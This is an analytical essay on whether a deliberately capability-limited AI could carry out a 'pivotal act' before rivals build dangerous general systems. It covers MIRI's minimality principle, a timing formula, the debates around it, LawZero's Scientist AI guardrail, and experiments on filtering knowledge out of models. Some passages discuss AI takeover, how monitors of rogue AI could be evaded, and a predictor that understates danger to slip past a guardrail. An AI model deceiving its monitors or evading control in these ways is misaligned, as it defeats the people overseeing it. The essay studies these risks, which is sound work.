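# Can a deliberately capability-limited AI act before rivals who build general systems?

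## The plan and the test it must pass

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do most of the thinking work people do. Several companies are trying to build it, and some researchers expect that a badly built AGI could kill everyone. If they are right, a careful developer cannot protect the world just by building its own system well, because a careless developer may build one later. One proposed answer is for the careful developer to build an AI with just enough ability to stop others from building a catastrophic one, and to use it before they succeed.

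The plan to build an AI with deliberately limited capabilities comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and above all from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders. Rivals, meanwhile, are training increasingly powerful general models without such limits. Whether the careful developer can still act first depends largely on how many months each takes.

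### The minimality principle

Yudkowsky stated the rule behind the plan in a 2017 encyclopedia entry, *Minimality principle*. He argued that when people build the first sufficiently advanced AI, making it slightly more powerful will also make it slightly more dangerous. Their AI should therefore carry out the least dangerous plan that keeps the AGIs close behind it from destroying the world "six months later".

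Yudkowsky judges a plan's danger by the thinking it demands from the AI, not by how risky its physical actions look. In a September 2021 written debate with Yudkowsky about the difficulty of AI safety, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested using an AI to make progress on safety research faster than humans can. The output would be only ideas, but Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He said he would rather have a superintelligence design machines at the molecular scale, which he also called lethally dangerous, but less so.

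The principle also applies inside the system. Yudkowsky treats an AI's search across every possible domain for ways to reach a goal as a dangerous event, though sometimes a necessary one. A designer can confine routine work to searches within a single domain and make wider searches rare and visible. The AI then needs permission for each wide search, and the operators check the result before it continues. This limit makes the system safer, but the checks take human time and slow the project down.

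MIRI (2017) placed the principle in a longer argument that works backwards from a good outcome. Humanity needs a stable period to work out what long-run future it wants. Before that, somebody has to end the "acute risk period", the years in which a catastrophic AGI might appear at any time. MIRI expected some new technology to end it, and thought the most likely way to get that technology soon enough was an early AGI working on a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks. This AGI should have the bare minimum of capabilities. MIRI expected alignment, the work of making an AI pursue what its operators intend, to be very hard already and each added capability to make it substantially harder.

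Finally, the developer needs tight secrecy, a trustworthy command and a lead long enough to spend substantial time on safety. In 2017 MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all its conditions.

MIRI calls the system a "minimal aligned AGI". Rob Bensinger of MIRI clarified that the developer over-engineers the system for safety and also keeps its capabilities as low as the task allows. The phrase can be misread as proposing a weak system in place of a carefully aligned one. The project therefore has to do all the safety work, and it can win back time in the race only by aiming for a lower capability than its rivals.

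MIRI (2024) reported that in 2023 it had shifted its priorities and made policy its first objective, in particular an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. It did so partly because it had become less hopeful that anyone would find technical solutions in time.

### Pivotal acts

A pivotal act is an action, taken with the help of an advanced AI, that prevents others from later building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's usual example is a swarm of self-replicating nanomachines that melts every GPU, the type of chip used to train and run AI models. He told Ngo that he does not plan to do this. The example only illustrates roughly how much power the real act would need.

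The *Pivotal act* entry in Arbital, the encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote up the minimality principle, defines the term more broadly, as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The entry deliberately restricts the term because people whose favourite project turns out to matter less than they hoped will be tempted to make a strained argument that it is still relevant. Curing cancer, for example, would be wonderful but not pivotal, because AI developers would carry on as before.

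Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up. The aces are superintelligences, with red aces good and black aces catastrophic. In this analogy, a company that sells voice assistants deals one more ordinary card. Slowing the deal by 1% would not fundamentally change the outcome either, but raising the red share of the remaining aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal.

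A developer can easily make a system that is perfectly safe but useless for the plan. Arbital's examples are Google Maps and a rock with a sum painted on it. For a limited AI to serve the plan, the developer has to find an act that decisively changes the situation and that the AI can perform without the abilities that would make it dangerous to build.

### Specialised, general and capability-limited systems

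A specialised system is an AI trained or designed for one domain, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins. General systems, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, learn many kinds of task, and their abilities grow together as developers scale them up with more data and computing power.

A capability-limited system is an AI that its developer deliberately keeps less capable, or less broad, than it could be. A company might stop training a general model early, keep it away from certain subjects, or build only specialised systems from the start. MIRI had in mind an AGI that its developer restricts to a few tasks. Under the narrow-first strategy, a developer instead seeks a decisive result with specialised systems alone, before anyone has a dangerous general one. That strategy depends on whether specialised systems can keep pace with general ones.

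### The alignment tax and the lead

*Alignment Tax*, an entry on the researchers' discussion site Alignment Forum, defines the tax as the extra money, developer time and computing needed to ensure that an AI is aligned, compared with building an unaligned alternative, plus any performance lost. According to the entry, the tax probably lies between two extremes. If it were zero, nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the other extreme, alignment would destroy all of the system's performance, and developers would have to choose between an unaligned AI and no benefit from AI at all.

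In a race, these drawbacks matter because they add months. If a safety measure lowers a model's performance, the model needs more training to get back to the same level. Extra money can speed up some of the work, but some steps must happen in order. A team cannot test a system before training it, or fix a fault before finding it in a test. Serial time is calendar time like this, which neither more people nor more computers can shorten.

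Yudkowsky's *Aligning adds time* (2017) compares a responsible project, which hurries where it can but keeps its chance of success above 25%, with a project that cuts every possible corner. Both have the same ideas and similar computing power. Yudkowsky proposed that the responsible project will ordinarily need at least 50% more serial time or two more years, whichever is less. He argued from analogies such as space probes and secure operating systems, and from his sense of how software projects go, but had no measurements of AI projects to draw on.

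In a race, the tax reduces a developer's lead, which is how many months before the next developer it reaches a given capability. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a list that Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in July 2017 and published later, describes an imaginary team with a system that it could push into rapid self-improvement within a year if it were reckless. The team tries to stop the system from thinking hard about geopolitics, and the system stops thinking at all, because a crucial part had been using hypothetical questions about geopolitics to manage an internal resource. The team then has to redesign and retrain the system while its rivals keep working. Soares warned readers not to treat his list as a representative sample of what might go wrong, but this invented example shows how a limit can cause delays long after the developer has decided to impose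 it.

MIRI's introduction to the list calls for a safety-conscious group with more than a year of lead and enough secrecy to avoid losing it immediately. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a more recent plan for a responsible company that is only 1 to 12 months ahead of the competitor that would otherwise overtake it. According to the summary, that lead is too short for a high degree of safety, and an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome.

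### Why the plan has a deadline

A developer with no rivals could take as long as safety required, but Yudkowsky argues for haste because dangerous capability spreads. In 2022 he estimated that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them, so actors with less and less of the world's computing power can do what at first only the leader could. He argued that if the strongest actors all held back, they would postpone the deadline but not remove it, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

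His other figures are of the same order. In the conversation with Ngo, he said that in the best case there would be three months to two years during which very few actors have AGI and can still choose not to scale it up to the point of disaster. The 2017 entry gives six months. These are one person's judgements, and the longest is eight times the shortest.

Under the 2022 estimate, a developer could have less than two years to act, because two years is when the fifth rival arrives and a single reckless rival is enough for a catastrophe. If the five arrived at even intervals, the first would arrive after about five months, close to the six months of the 2017 entry. To count on the full two years, a developer would have to trust every earlier rival to hold back.

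The plan tries to gain time by acting at a lower level of capability. Yudkowsky's two years begin when the leading developer is able to destroy the world. If a pivotal act requires less capability than that, the careful developer can begin it before the two years start.

### The test in symbols

The race comes down to a comparison of two dates, and five quantities fix them:

- T is the number of months that a corner-cutting rival needs to reach dangerous capability.
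- f is the share of that time which the same rival would need to reach the capability that the pivotal act requires.
- τ (the Greek letter tau) is the fraction of extra time that safety work and limits add.
- d is the number of months that the act itself takes.
- L is the head start in months, that is, the lead that the careful project would have if both developers worked at the same pace.

Start the clock when the careful project starts. The rival reaches dangerous capability at month T + L. The careful project has a shorter distance to cover, fT months at the rival's pace, but safety and limits stretch this to (1+τ)fT, and then the act takes d months more. The limited project acts first if

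(1+τ)fT + d ≤ T + L

The following sections estimate these quantities. The formula is this report's own bookkeeping; neither MIRI nor Yudkowsky wrote the plan down in this form.

Solving for L gives the head start that the project needs:

L ≥ [(1+τ)f − 1]T + d

The head start the limited project needs depends on the product (1+τ)f. When the product equals 1, the lower target saves exactly as much time as safety and limits add, so the head start only has to cover the time the act takes. Yudkowsky's 50% for τ, for instance, would cancel the saving from an f of two thirds. If the product is below 1, the project gains time, possibly enough to act first even if it started behind. If the product is above 1, the project needs a larger head start the longer the race lasts. If the act needs all the capability that makes the rival dangerous, f is 1 and the requirement becomes L ≥ τT + d, so aiming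 low saves no time.

The quantities also depend on one another. If MIRI was right that added capabilities make alignment harder, a lower f also lowers τ, and the plan benefits from both. Limits can also have the opposite effect, as they did for Soares's imaginary team. L shrinks if a rival steals or copies the leader's methods, which is why MIRI put secrecy among its conditions. The test covers only timing, so a project can pass it and still lose control of its own AI or find that the act does not work.

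The share f is a share of time, so a system that needs less capability than the rival's may not arrive much earlier. If a measure of capability doubles at regular intervals, a system with half the rival's final capability arrives just one doubling earlier. An act that needs "only half" the capability of a dangerous AI could therefore leave f close to 1. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic and holds that no act weak enough to be safe would be strong enough to stop the other developers.

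## Deciding what the AI must do, and how capable it must be

The careful project's choice of what its AI will do determines both f, which depends on the capability required, and d, which is how long the act takes. If Yudkowsky's argument against weak acts holds, f is close to 1.

### Yudkowsky's case against weak acts

In a 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky argued that most proposals to use AI only for some safe-sounding task fail because a harmless system may do nothing to stop a careless rival. Arbital illustrates this point with Google Maps. He holds that the other proposals fail because the task turns out to need very powerful thinking.

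Yudkowsky argues that people cannot stop all rival developers with their present abilities, because those developers are about as able as they are and do not want to stop. The project must therefore rely on an AI that works out things its operators were not even close to working out themselves. He calls burning all GPUs a "mild overestimate" of the power required, so he puts the minimum only a little lower.

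Yudkowsky argues that a developer cannot build an AI with that one ability and no others, because skills generalise beyond the task that produced them. Training a system to drive red cars very well, for example, also teaches it to drive blue ones, because the two tasks need nearly the same methods. The developer also cannot rehearse burning every GPU, since people would notice the first failed attempt, so the AI has to apply what it learned on small, safe tasks to a huge and dangerous one.

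He concludes that "there are no pivotal weak acts," and that anyone who performs a pivotal act will be running a system that could kill everybody and will depend on its design to prevent that, as the operators of a nuclear reactor do.

This conclusion means the project would not save the time it hoped to by aiming for a less capable AI, but it does not rule the plan out, because MIRI always expected the developer to do the full alignment work. The careful project could even have further to go than its rival, if preventing a catastrophe takes more capability than causing one (f above 1). Bensinger thinks attackers have the advantage, and that an aligned AI only as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones would therefore not protect people for long.

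### How well the premises hold up

People disagree about whether anything has to stop rivals outright, though few would dispute that harmless tools leave them free to carry on. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He expects aligned AI to lower the risk in several ways at once, none of which has to be decisive: it can advance safety research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up the "free energy", the unclaimed opportunities that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. Whether this answers Yudkowsky depends on what one reckless system could do in a world already full of capable aligned ones. Christiano thinks it would find little left to exploit, while Yudkowsky and Bensinger think it would still find a way to win.

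The premise I find easiest to doubt is about insight.

 

Yudkowsky reasons that people have failed to stop AI development because they could not work out how. But people also leave things undone because the work is too large or expensive. An AI that did ordinary expert work in enormous quantities, such as repairing faulty code across the internet, could change a great deal without any superhuman ideas.

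Ngo's objection supports this doubt. In a later conversation from the same series, on whether AI's effects on the world would arrive suddenly, Ngo argued that sharp thresholds should be rare because humans fill the gaps at every stage where AI falls short (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021). He suggested that culture was a sharp threshold for our ancestors only because they had no other intelligent species to learn it from. If he is right, a team of people and AIs could manage a difficult project well before any AI could manage it alone.

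Yudkowsky partly agreed. He expects people to build industries in which humans do most of the work and AI does one thing, and to stop there. He does not expect AI at that stage to produce "whole new things" that depend on many different abilities humans lack. He also guessed that the history of AI would have some odd thresholds of its own, as human history did.

For a pivotal act, much depends on whether the developer can divide the work. If people can do nine steps out of ten, the AI needs only the missing skill and f falls, but human help makes little difference if the act needs several superhuman skills working together. Christiano expects early powerful AI to carry out impressive projects by dividing the work. Developers would train it on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those abilities in large collaborations that at first include many people. But rivals can organise their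 work the same way, so human help also brings dangerous capability closer.

The claim that no weak act exists is hard to prove. Yudkowsky says people have looked for one and not found it. But Bensinger, who shares most of his outlook, wrote in the comments on a post by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch that "there just hasn't been very much serious analysis and debate about pathways". Yudkowsky also told Ngo that he has in mind a different act that is easier to align than melting GPUs, but he did not describe it, so outsiders cannot check his estimate of the minimum capability needed against his best candidate.

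Yudkowsky's premise about generalisation has better evidence. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, he recalled an old debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected that developers would have to train AI separately in many domains. The language model GPT-3 then generalised more widely, with a simpler design, than even Yudkowsky had predicted. Bensinger adds that human brains have no specialised parts for chemistry or physics. The general ability to model physical surroundings turned out to work for every science.

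Driving red cars and driving blue cars are nearly the same problem, though, and the useful and dangerous tasks may be less alike. Ngo proposed an AI trained only to prove theorems, which might far surpass humans at mathematics without having goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky did not rule this out. He said that a system that had memorised a great many shallow patterns might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach, but that he knew of no theorem whose proof would save the world. He also thought that an AI trained on subjects like mathematics would probably be safe at the level of a "village idiot", and worried more about one at the level of Einstein.

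That concession shifts the argument from whether a developer can build a narrow and fairly safe system to whether it is worth building, since the developer may well succeed and still have no act for it to perform.

### One developer's act or many actors' outcome

Critch accepts that one actor cannot safely change the whole world with a weak AI. He concludes that no single actor should try. Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, considers a company that plans to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force, through sabotage, threats or mass propaganda. He argues that the intention does damage long before the act:

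- The company needs staff who will tolerate a hostile stance toward the rest of the world, so other institutions will not want to work with it.
- As the team grows, its members begin to suspect one another of abandoning the plan.
- Once they have a powerful system, they feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves.
- People who leave carry the plan to other companies, which then fear for their property and physical safety and race harder.

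In the test, the last effect shortens T because the rivals reach dangerous capability sooner. Critch does not measure this effect. One commenter replied that companies already have more than enough reasons to race, so one more intention would hardly matter.

Critch proposes instead that the company show neutral but influential outsiders what its systems can do, well before it has AGI, and let them help build regulation. He wants humanity to have ways of shutting down dangerous hardware in an emergency, but he objects to AI companies planning them.

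John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubted that demonstrations would be enough. He pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. The world has not banned this research, despite frightening demonstrations and ideas for regulation. Yudkowsky challenged Critch to get it banned first, as a much easier task. Critch admitted that he might bet the same way as Yudkowsky, but thought giving up on mainstream institutions was unproductive. A year later Wentworth partly retracted his objection because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI development, though he still saw no ban coming.

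In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) separates the result from the way people reach it. His example is an "AI immune system", which combines a far more secure internet with a network of devices that disable hardware that seems to be running a rogue AI. Building it would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed a part. He considers the process safer because the world changes piece by piece and nobody has to fear a sudden takeover.

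Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and thought Critch's proposal sounded milder only because it was vague. Bensinger welcomed the search for processes but did not want to rule out pivotal acts. He argued that each added actor and step makes a plan harder to check and slows the careful projects, which he already expects to be much slower than careless ones. He put the chance that a process saves the future at about 2–5%. A commenter who favours gradual change gave planned pivotal acts about the same odds.

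These are guesses, but the dispute does show that when d starts depends on who acts. A company acting alone starts acting when its AI is ready, but governments and other companies can start a shared process earlier, with weaker AI or none. Part of a long d can therefore pass while the careful project is still building its system.

### Four possible uses compared

The table compares four uses of a limited AI. The durations are rough judgements, because no one in these debates said how long each would take.

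| Use | Ability needed | Time the act takes | Effect on rivals | Could an equally capable rival undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning all GPUs | Designing molecular machines and controlling them across the open world | Perhaps short, followed by permanent enforcement | Stops them only if it also blocks replacement hardware | Perhaps, with defences or chips that the machines fail to recognise |
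| Automated safety research | Anything from useful suggestions to research beyond human experts | Months to years, because experiments follow one another | Stops nobody; makes safety cheaper for willing developers | It can simply ignore the results |
| Defensive hardening | Expert work on a huge scale, and more to detect rogue AI | Years, because owners and states must install the defences | Delays an attack or limits the harm | Partly, by finding one remaining weakness |
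| Evidence for governments | Enough to demonstrate a danger convincingly | Probably years of persuasion and negotiation | Stops every developer that governments can bind and inspect | Yes, by cheating or by winning its own government's protection |

Burning GPUs comes closest to stopping everyone, but Wentworth noted that it would not be pivotal unless something also prevented people from making new chips. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about destroying chip factories. A generation later, he says, people would have rebuilt them, or better algorithms would allow AGI on old hardware. The developer also has to survive the response. Christiano argues that states would correctly see such power as a threat to their existence, and that Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly they would react. A system that can design the machines, control them everywhere and withstand governments is very capable,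 which puts f near 1 or above.

A less destructive act can require an equally capable AI. Bensinger likes the idea of using AGI to make fast-running simulations of human brains, so that thousands of copies of the best thinkers could watch the world's AI projects and intervene locally. This would destroy much less property, but the AI would need to be exceptionally good at neuroscience.

AI can begin to automate safety research at a much lower level of capability. Christiano expects AI to generate ideas, find problems in them and suggest changes well before it can double the pace of AI research. He also argues that people can usually check research results far more easily than they can produce them. Yudkowsky doubts that humans could check the results that matter most. Even if Christiano is right, a careless rival does not have to adopt the results, and the same AI may speed up the rival's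 work on capabilities. Safety research therefore helps mainly by reducing τ, the extra time that safety requires. It counts as acting against rivals only if something else makes them use the results.

Hardening depends heavily on what the defenders want to protect. A commenter with a career in hardware and software explained in response to *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that engineers can already make some machines practically impossible to hack, without superhuman AI. Such a machine runs fixed code from memory that software cannot alter, accepts only a narrow set of authenticated messages, and has backup hardware that catches errors.

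A monitor that looks for rogue AI cannot be so closed, because it has to read whatever traffic the suspected AI sends. Another commenter set out the resulting choices. An imprecise monitor either shuts down computers constantly or misses real threats. A precise monitor that never changes has to work from the start, even against kinds of AI that did not exist when engineers built it. If engineers keep updating it, an attacker can target the updates or the people who write them. So modest hardening is possible early, but finding and stopping a rival's system requires abilities close to the rival's own.

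Biological defences have a similar limit. They could stop an AI from killing people with engineered diseases, but a rival could still train its model, and that model might kill people in another way.

Producing evidence for governments requires the least capable AI, since a system can reveal a danger without being able to overcome the world's defences, but it depends most on people. A frightening demonstration might lead governments to halt together, or it might convince one of them that it needs to get the same system first. Christiano thinks success through ordinary policy influence would be unusual by historical standards, but still far more likely than Yudkowsky's overall odds of survival would suggest. The case for this use depends on a judgement about politics that a more capable AI does not settle.

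### What an earlier act gives up

The value of a modest act depends on how long AI stays in the range between useful and dangerous. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he now thought this range was somewhat wider than he once had, because AlphaGo and its successors took a couple of years to go from professional strength at Go to beating everyone. But he also thought AI was crossing such ranges faster over time, since Go had taken less time than chess. Christiano, who expects gradual progress, agrees that AI could go from doing a tiny share of the world's intellectual work to doing a large majority of it within a few years. On either view, AI would probably stay in the range for a few years at most.

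Suppose that a rival needs 36 months to reach dangerous capability, and that safety and limits add Yudkowsky's 50% to the careful project's time. The head start the project needs then depends on how early the act becomes possible:

| Months between the act's capability and dangerous capability, at the rival's pace | f | Head start needed, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 18 + d |
| 6 | 0.83 | 9 + d |
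| 12 | 0.67 | d |
| 24 | 0.33 | d − 18 |

With a gap of two years, the project could start well behind and still act first if the act is quick. But modest acts are usually slow, because they depend on other people. If evidence becomes available at month 12 of the rival's schedule but governments then take three years to agree and enforce a halt, d is 36 and the project needs a head start of 18 months. An instantaneous act at the full dangerous level needs the same head start, so the lower target gives no advantage here, although governments could change that by starting before the evidence is complete.

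A modest act may also achieve only a delay. If it delays every rival by some months but doesn't delay the careful project, the project has that much longer to carry out a stronger act. One critic told Yudkowsky that ten more years would be pivotal for someone who expected disaster within two, but Yudkowsky did not think the world would obviously be better off after those ten years. The delay is worth having only if the project can use it, for example to finish safety work that it could not otherwise complete in time.

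### Signs of a badly chosen act

An act is badly chosen if a reckless developer could carry on much as before. Plans to improve public debate or publish safety methods often fail this test, however valuable they are. A plan may also fail because it works only against today's rivals. By the time the careful project acts, its competitors may have systems as capable as its own, and a defence that those systems can defeat would give very little protection.

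The developer should also worry when the list of required abilities keeps growing. A team that set out to repair software may find that it needs an AI able to recognise any rogue system anywhere, then one able to predict how governments and companies will react. Each addition raises f, so the original estimate of the race no longer applies. The developer should also worry if nobody can divide the act into parts that the team can rehearse safely.

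These problems are hard to see when the plan is vague. The developer has no basis for estimating d if it cannot name who would install the defences, enforce the ban or confront a country that refuses. If it can name them but intends to wait until the AI is ready before approaching them, it is wasting time in which they could already be working.

Other signs appear in how staff and rivals behave. Staff may start to treat every outsider as an enemy, or want to use the system mainly because they finally have it. Rivals who learn of the plan may speed up their own work. The developer then has less time than when it chose the act, and may need to choose a different one.

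## Choosing how to limit the system

After choosing an act, the developer has to decide which abilities its AI will lack. The developer can train much the same general model as its rivals and then remove or lock away some of the model's abilities, or build a different kind of system from the start.

How a developer limits its system largely determines whether the project can keep up with rivals. A developer that trains a frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its time, stays close to its rivals but faces most of the same dangers during training. A different kind of system may be safer to train, but the progress of general models is then a poor guide to how fast the project will move, and the system may never become able to perform the act.

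### Keeping three properties apart

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre traces the danger of AGI to its combination of autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling a broad range of tasks) and intelligence (skill at mental work). He thinks developers can safely build "Tool AI", which may be extremely capable as long as it does not have a high degree of all three. For example, a tool might be superhuman in a single field, or it might cover many fields but need constant human direction.

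Aguirre's rule is looser than the minimality principle because he accepts a highly intelligent system if the developer gives up breadth or independence. He also expects people to combine several tools into larger systems under human oversight. These combinations need care, because a broad question-answering model and a program that acts on its answers can together be intelligent, broad and independent. The system then remains a tool only because of the human checks, and a rival can skip them to work faster.

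Aguirre does not expect one company to win a race this way. He thinks companies are chasing a share of the world's $100 trillion annual output and that states fear losing a military advantage, so both will keep going unless governments stop them. He proposes legal caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, with controls built into the chips. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability for harm, and developers of more limited systems would get some protection from liability.

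Aguirre's proposal would limit every developer at once. He thinks governments could enforce the limit because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips. A developer acting alone could learn from the proposal what a safer system might look like, but not how to beat a rival that builds AGI anyway.

### Training for one domain

A developer that trains its system for a single domain gives up generality. Aguirre points out that such systems already beat people at Go, chess and drone racing. The developer has to retrain such a system before it can do a new task.

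A system that has learned only protein chemistry is safer than a general one because it has had no practice at writing software or persuading people. Ngo's theorem prover would be similarly narrow.

This safety requires the developer to know in advance which domain the act needs. If the act also turns out to require computer security or logistics, the system can't help with those, and the team must train another one or do that work itself. A rival with a general model can use it for every part of a project. The specialised project therefore has a chance only if its domain covers the hard part of the act and its system does that part at least as well as a general model would.

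### A predictor without goals of its own

Another approach keeps the system broad and intelligent but tries to leave out goals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build such a system, which he calls Scientist AI. LawZero's *Research* page divides agency into goal-directedness, intelligence and affordances (what a system can do in the world). LawZero wants to limit a system's goals and affordances while making it as intelligent as possible.

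Scientist AI is meant to report how likely things are and to have no preference about what happens. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how it would work.

Software first rewrites the training material so that claims and facts look different, a step called contextualisation. If a company's website says that a drug is safe, the system learns only that the company made this claim on a certain date, and has to work out why. The claim may be true, or the company may be mistaken or want to sell the drug. The software presents only direct measurements, completed computations and proven statements as facts.

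A neural network called the Predictor then learns to estimate probabilities from this material. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that a perfect reasoner would assign after starting from some prior belief and taking all the evidence into account. If P₀ is the prior and Dₙ the set of n pieces of evidence, the target is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where y is the statement in question and x is the context. The Predictor's answer, Q(y | x), should come as close to this as the available computing power allows. For harder questions, another component proposes possible explanations, and the Predictor judges them and averages over them.

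Ordinary code, which people can inspect, decides what to do with the answers. Before releasing one, it asks the Predictor how likely the release is to cause a specified harm. It compares the odds of harm, p/(1−p), with and without the release, and withholds the answer if

log(odds if released) − log(odds if withheld) > α

where α is a threshold that people choose. If an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, for example, the difference is about 0.7 in natural logarithms. A rise from 0.01% to 0.02% gives almost the same number, because the test measures the relative increase in risk.

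The guardrail works only if the Predictor is honest about harm, and in the safety case LawZero published in July 2026, Bengio and colleagues argue that it would be. To get past the guardrail and do serious damage, a Predictor would have to understate danger consistently across many related questions. They argue that only a tiny share of possible Predictors would make such coordinated errors. They also require that training never reward the system for what happens after people use its answers, a property they call consequence invariance. Without such a reward, training does not directly favor the rare dangerous Predictors and could reach one only by accident. From these assumptions they prove that the probability of getting a dangerous one is small.

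The proof depends on assumptions that nobody has yet shown a real system to meet. Contextualisation is the weakest point, because Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve but give no completed algorithm for it. They also define safety relative to the posterior, so even a perfectly honest Predictor will miss a danger that the evidence does not reveal. They do not address deliberate misuse or honest mistakes, or show that an agent built around the Predictor would be safe.

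The missing argument about agents matters here because somebody has to carry out a pivotal act. If people act on the Predictor's answers themselves, they still have to check its plans, which Yudkowsky doubts humans could do. Bengio would reply that they can ask the Predictor about a plan's consequences. That is reasonable if the Predictor is honest, but it makes the whole strategy depend on the safety case.

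#### Whether Scientist AI could keep up

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary for the public, claims that accuracy does not have to be traded for safety, because the honesty that makes the system useful also makes deception unlikely. If this is right, the alignment tax on a finished Predictor could be very small. But the claim is only about accuracy, and the outcome of a race also depends on how long the system takes to build and what it can do. Bengio and colleagues say that competitive performance depends on separate assumptions about whether the training works well.

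The method for training Scientist AI also excludes reinforcement learning that rewards a system for changing the world in a desired way. Companies today reward their models for answers that people approve of, and an agent can learn a great deal by trial and error. Scientist AI would have to reach similar abilities without that practice, or get them from the code around it.

LawZero cannot settle for a less intelligent system, at least for the first planned use of Scientist AI, which is to watch other companies' AI agents and block harmful actions. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that such a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero would therefore have to match the intelligence of frontier systems while using a training method that no frontier company has tried at scale.

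LawZero's resources make this very hard to do alone. It launched with 15 staff and US$30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026) reported that by July 2026 it had roughly 40 staff and hoped to reach 100 within a year. In September LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. The money will help fund more researchers, a Berlin office and dedicated computers in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

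For comparison, Patriquin gives OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 as US$852 billion. The ratio of well over 2,000 to one exaggerates the difference in what each can spend, because a valuation is not a budget. Still, even the full government grant is a tiny fraction of the AI industry's annual investment, which Aguirre puts at hundreds of billions of dollars.

Bengio told The Guardian, in remarks that TRT World repeated, that he wants to demonstrate LawZero's method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at frontier scale. He does not claim that LawZero will get ahead of its rivals. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027. LawZero's vice-president of operations, Catherine Saine, told Patriquin that it might build its method into other companies' models, and perhaps one day offer a complete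 alternative to them.

A guardrail restrains only the developers who install it, and a careless rival may not. LawZero might help the careful project more by speeding up safety research. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on Scientist AI, lists helping people build even smarter AI more safely as one of the system's main uses. That would reduce τ for a frontier developer willing to use Scientist AI.

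### Removing knowledge from a general model

A developer can also build a general model that lacks knowledge of a dangerous subject, either by filtering the subject out of the training data or by using unlearning, which tries to erase the knowledge after training.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) from scratch, and trained each on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The strict filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious vocabulary. That removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a second AI reviewed the documents flagged in the final phase and put the harmless ones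 back.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about subjects such as modifying viruses. O'Brien and colleagues found that they did no worse than an unfiltered model on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. The filter used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training. The filtered models still lacked most of the missing knowledge after the team simulated an attack by training them on about 300 million tokens of the removed material.

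The models were small, and the team did not try to make them competitive with the best models of their size. The tests show that a filtered model can keep its general knowledge, but they don't show whether a frontier model would stay as good at difficult research close to the subject that was filtered out.

Other experiments suggest that most of the loss falls on neighbouring fields. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed it from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They hid only the medical words and phrases rather than discarding whole documents. Their largest models scored close to chance on medical exams and slightly worse in biology, with no loss in other subjects. These models predicted medical text as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing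 power. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers who want to filter much larger models.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compared filtering with unlearning in models of about one billion parameters, again with medicine as the target. It also tested a new method, which removes medical documents and then, after every 50 steps of ordinary training, takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. The table shows how much worse each model was at giving correct answers than an unfiltered model.

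| Method | Loss in medicine | Loss in biology | Loss in general knowledge | Medical text needed to undo it, in millions of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing whole documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Hiding medical words | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Removing documents and suppressing medicine during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 |

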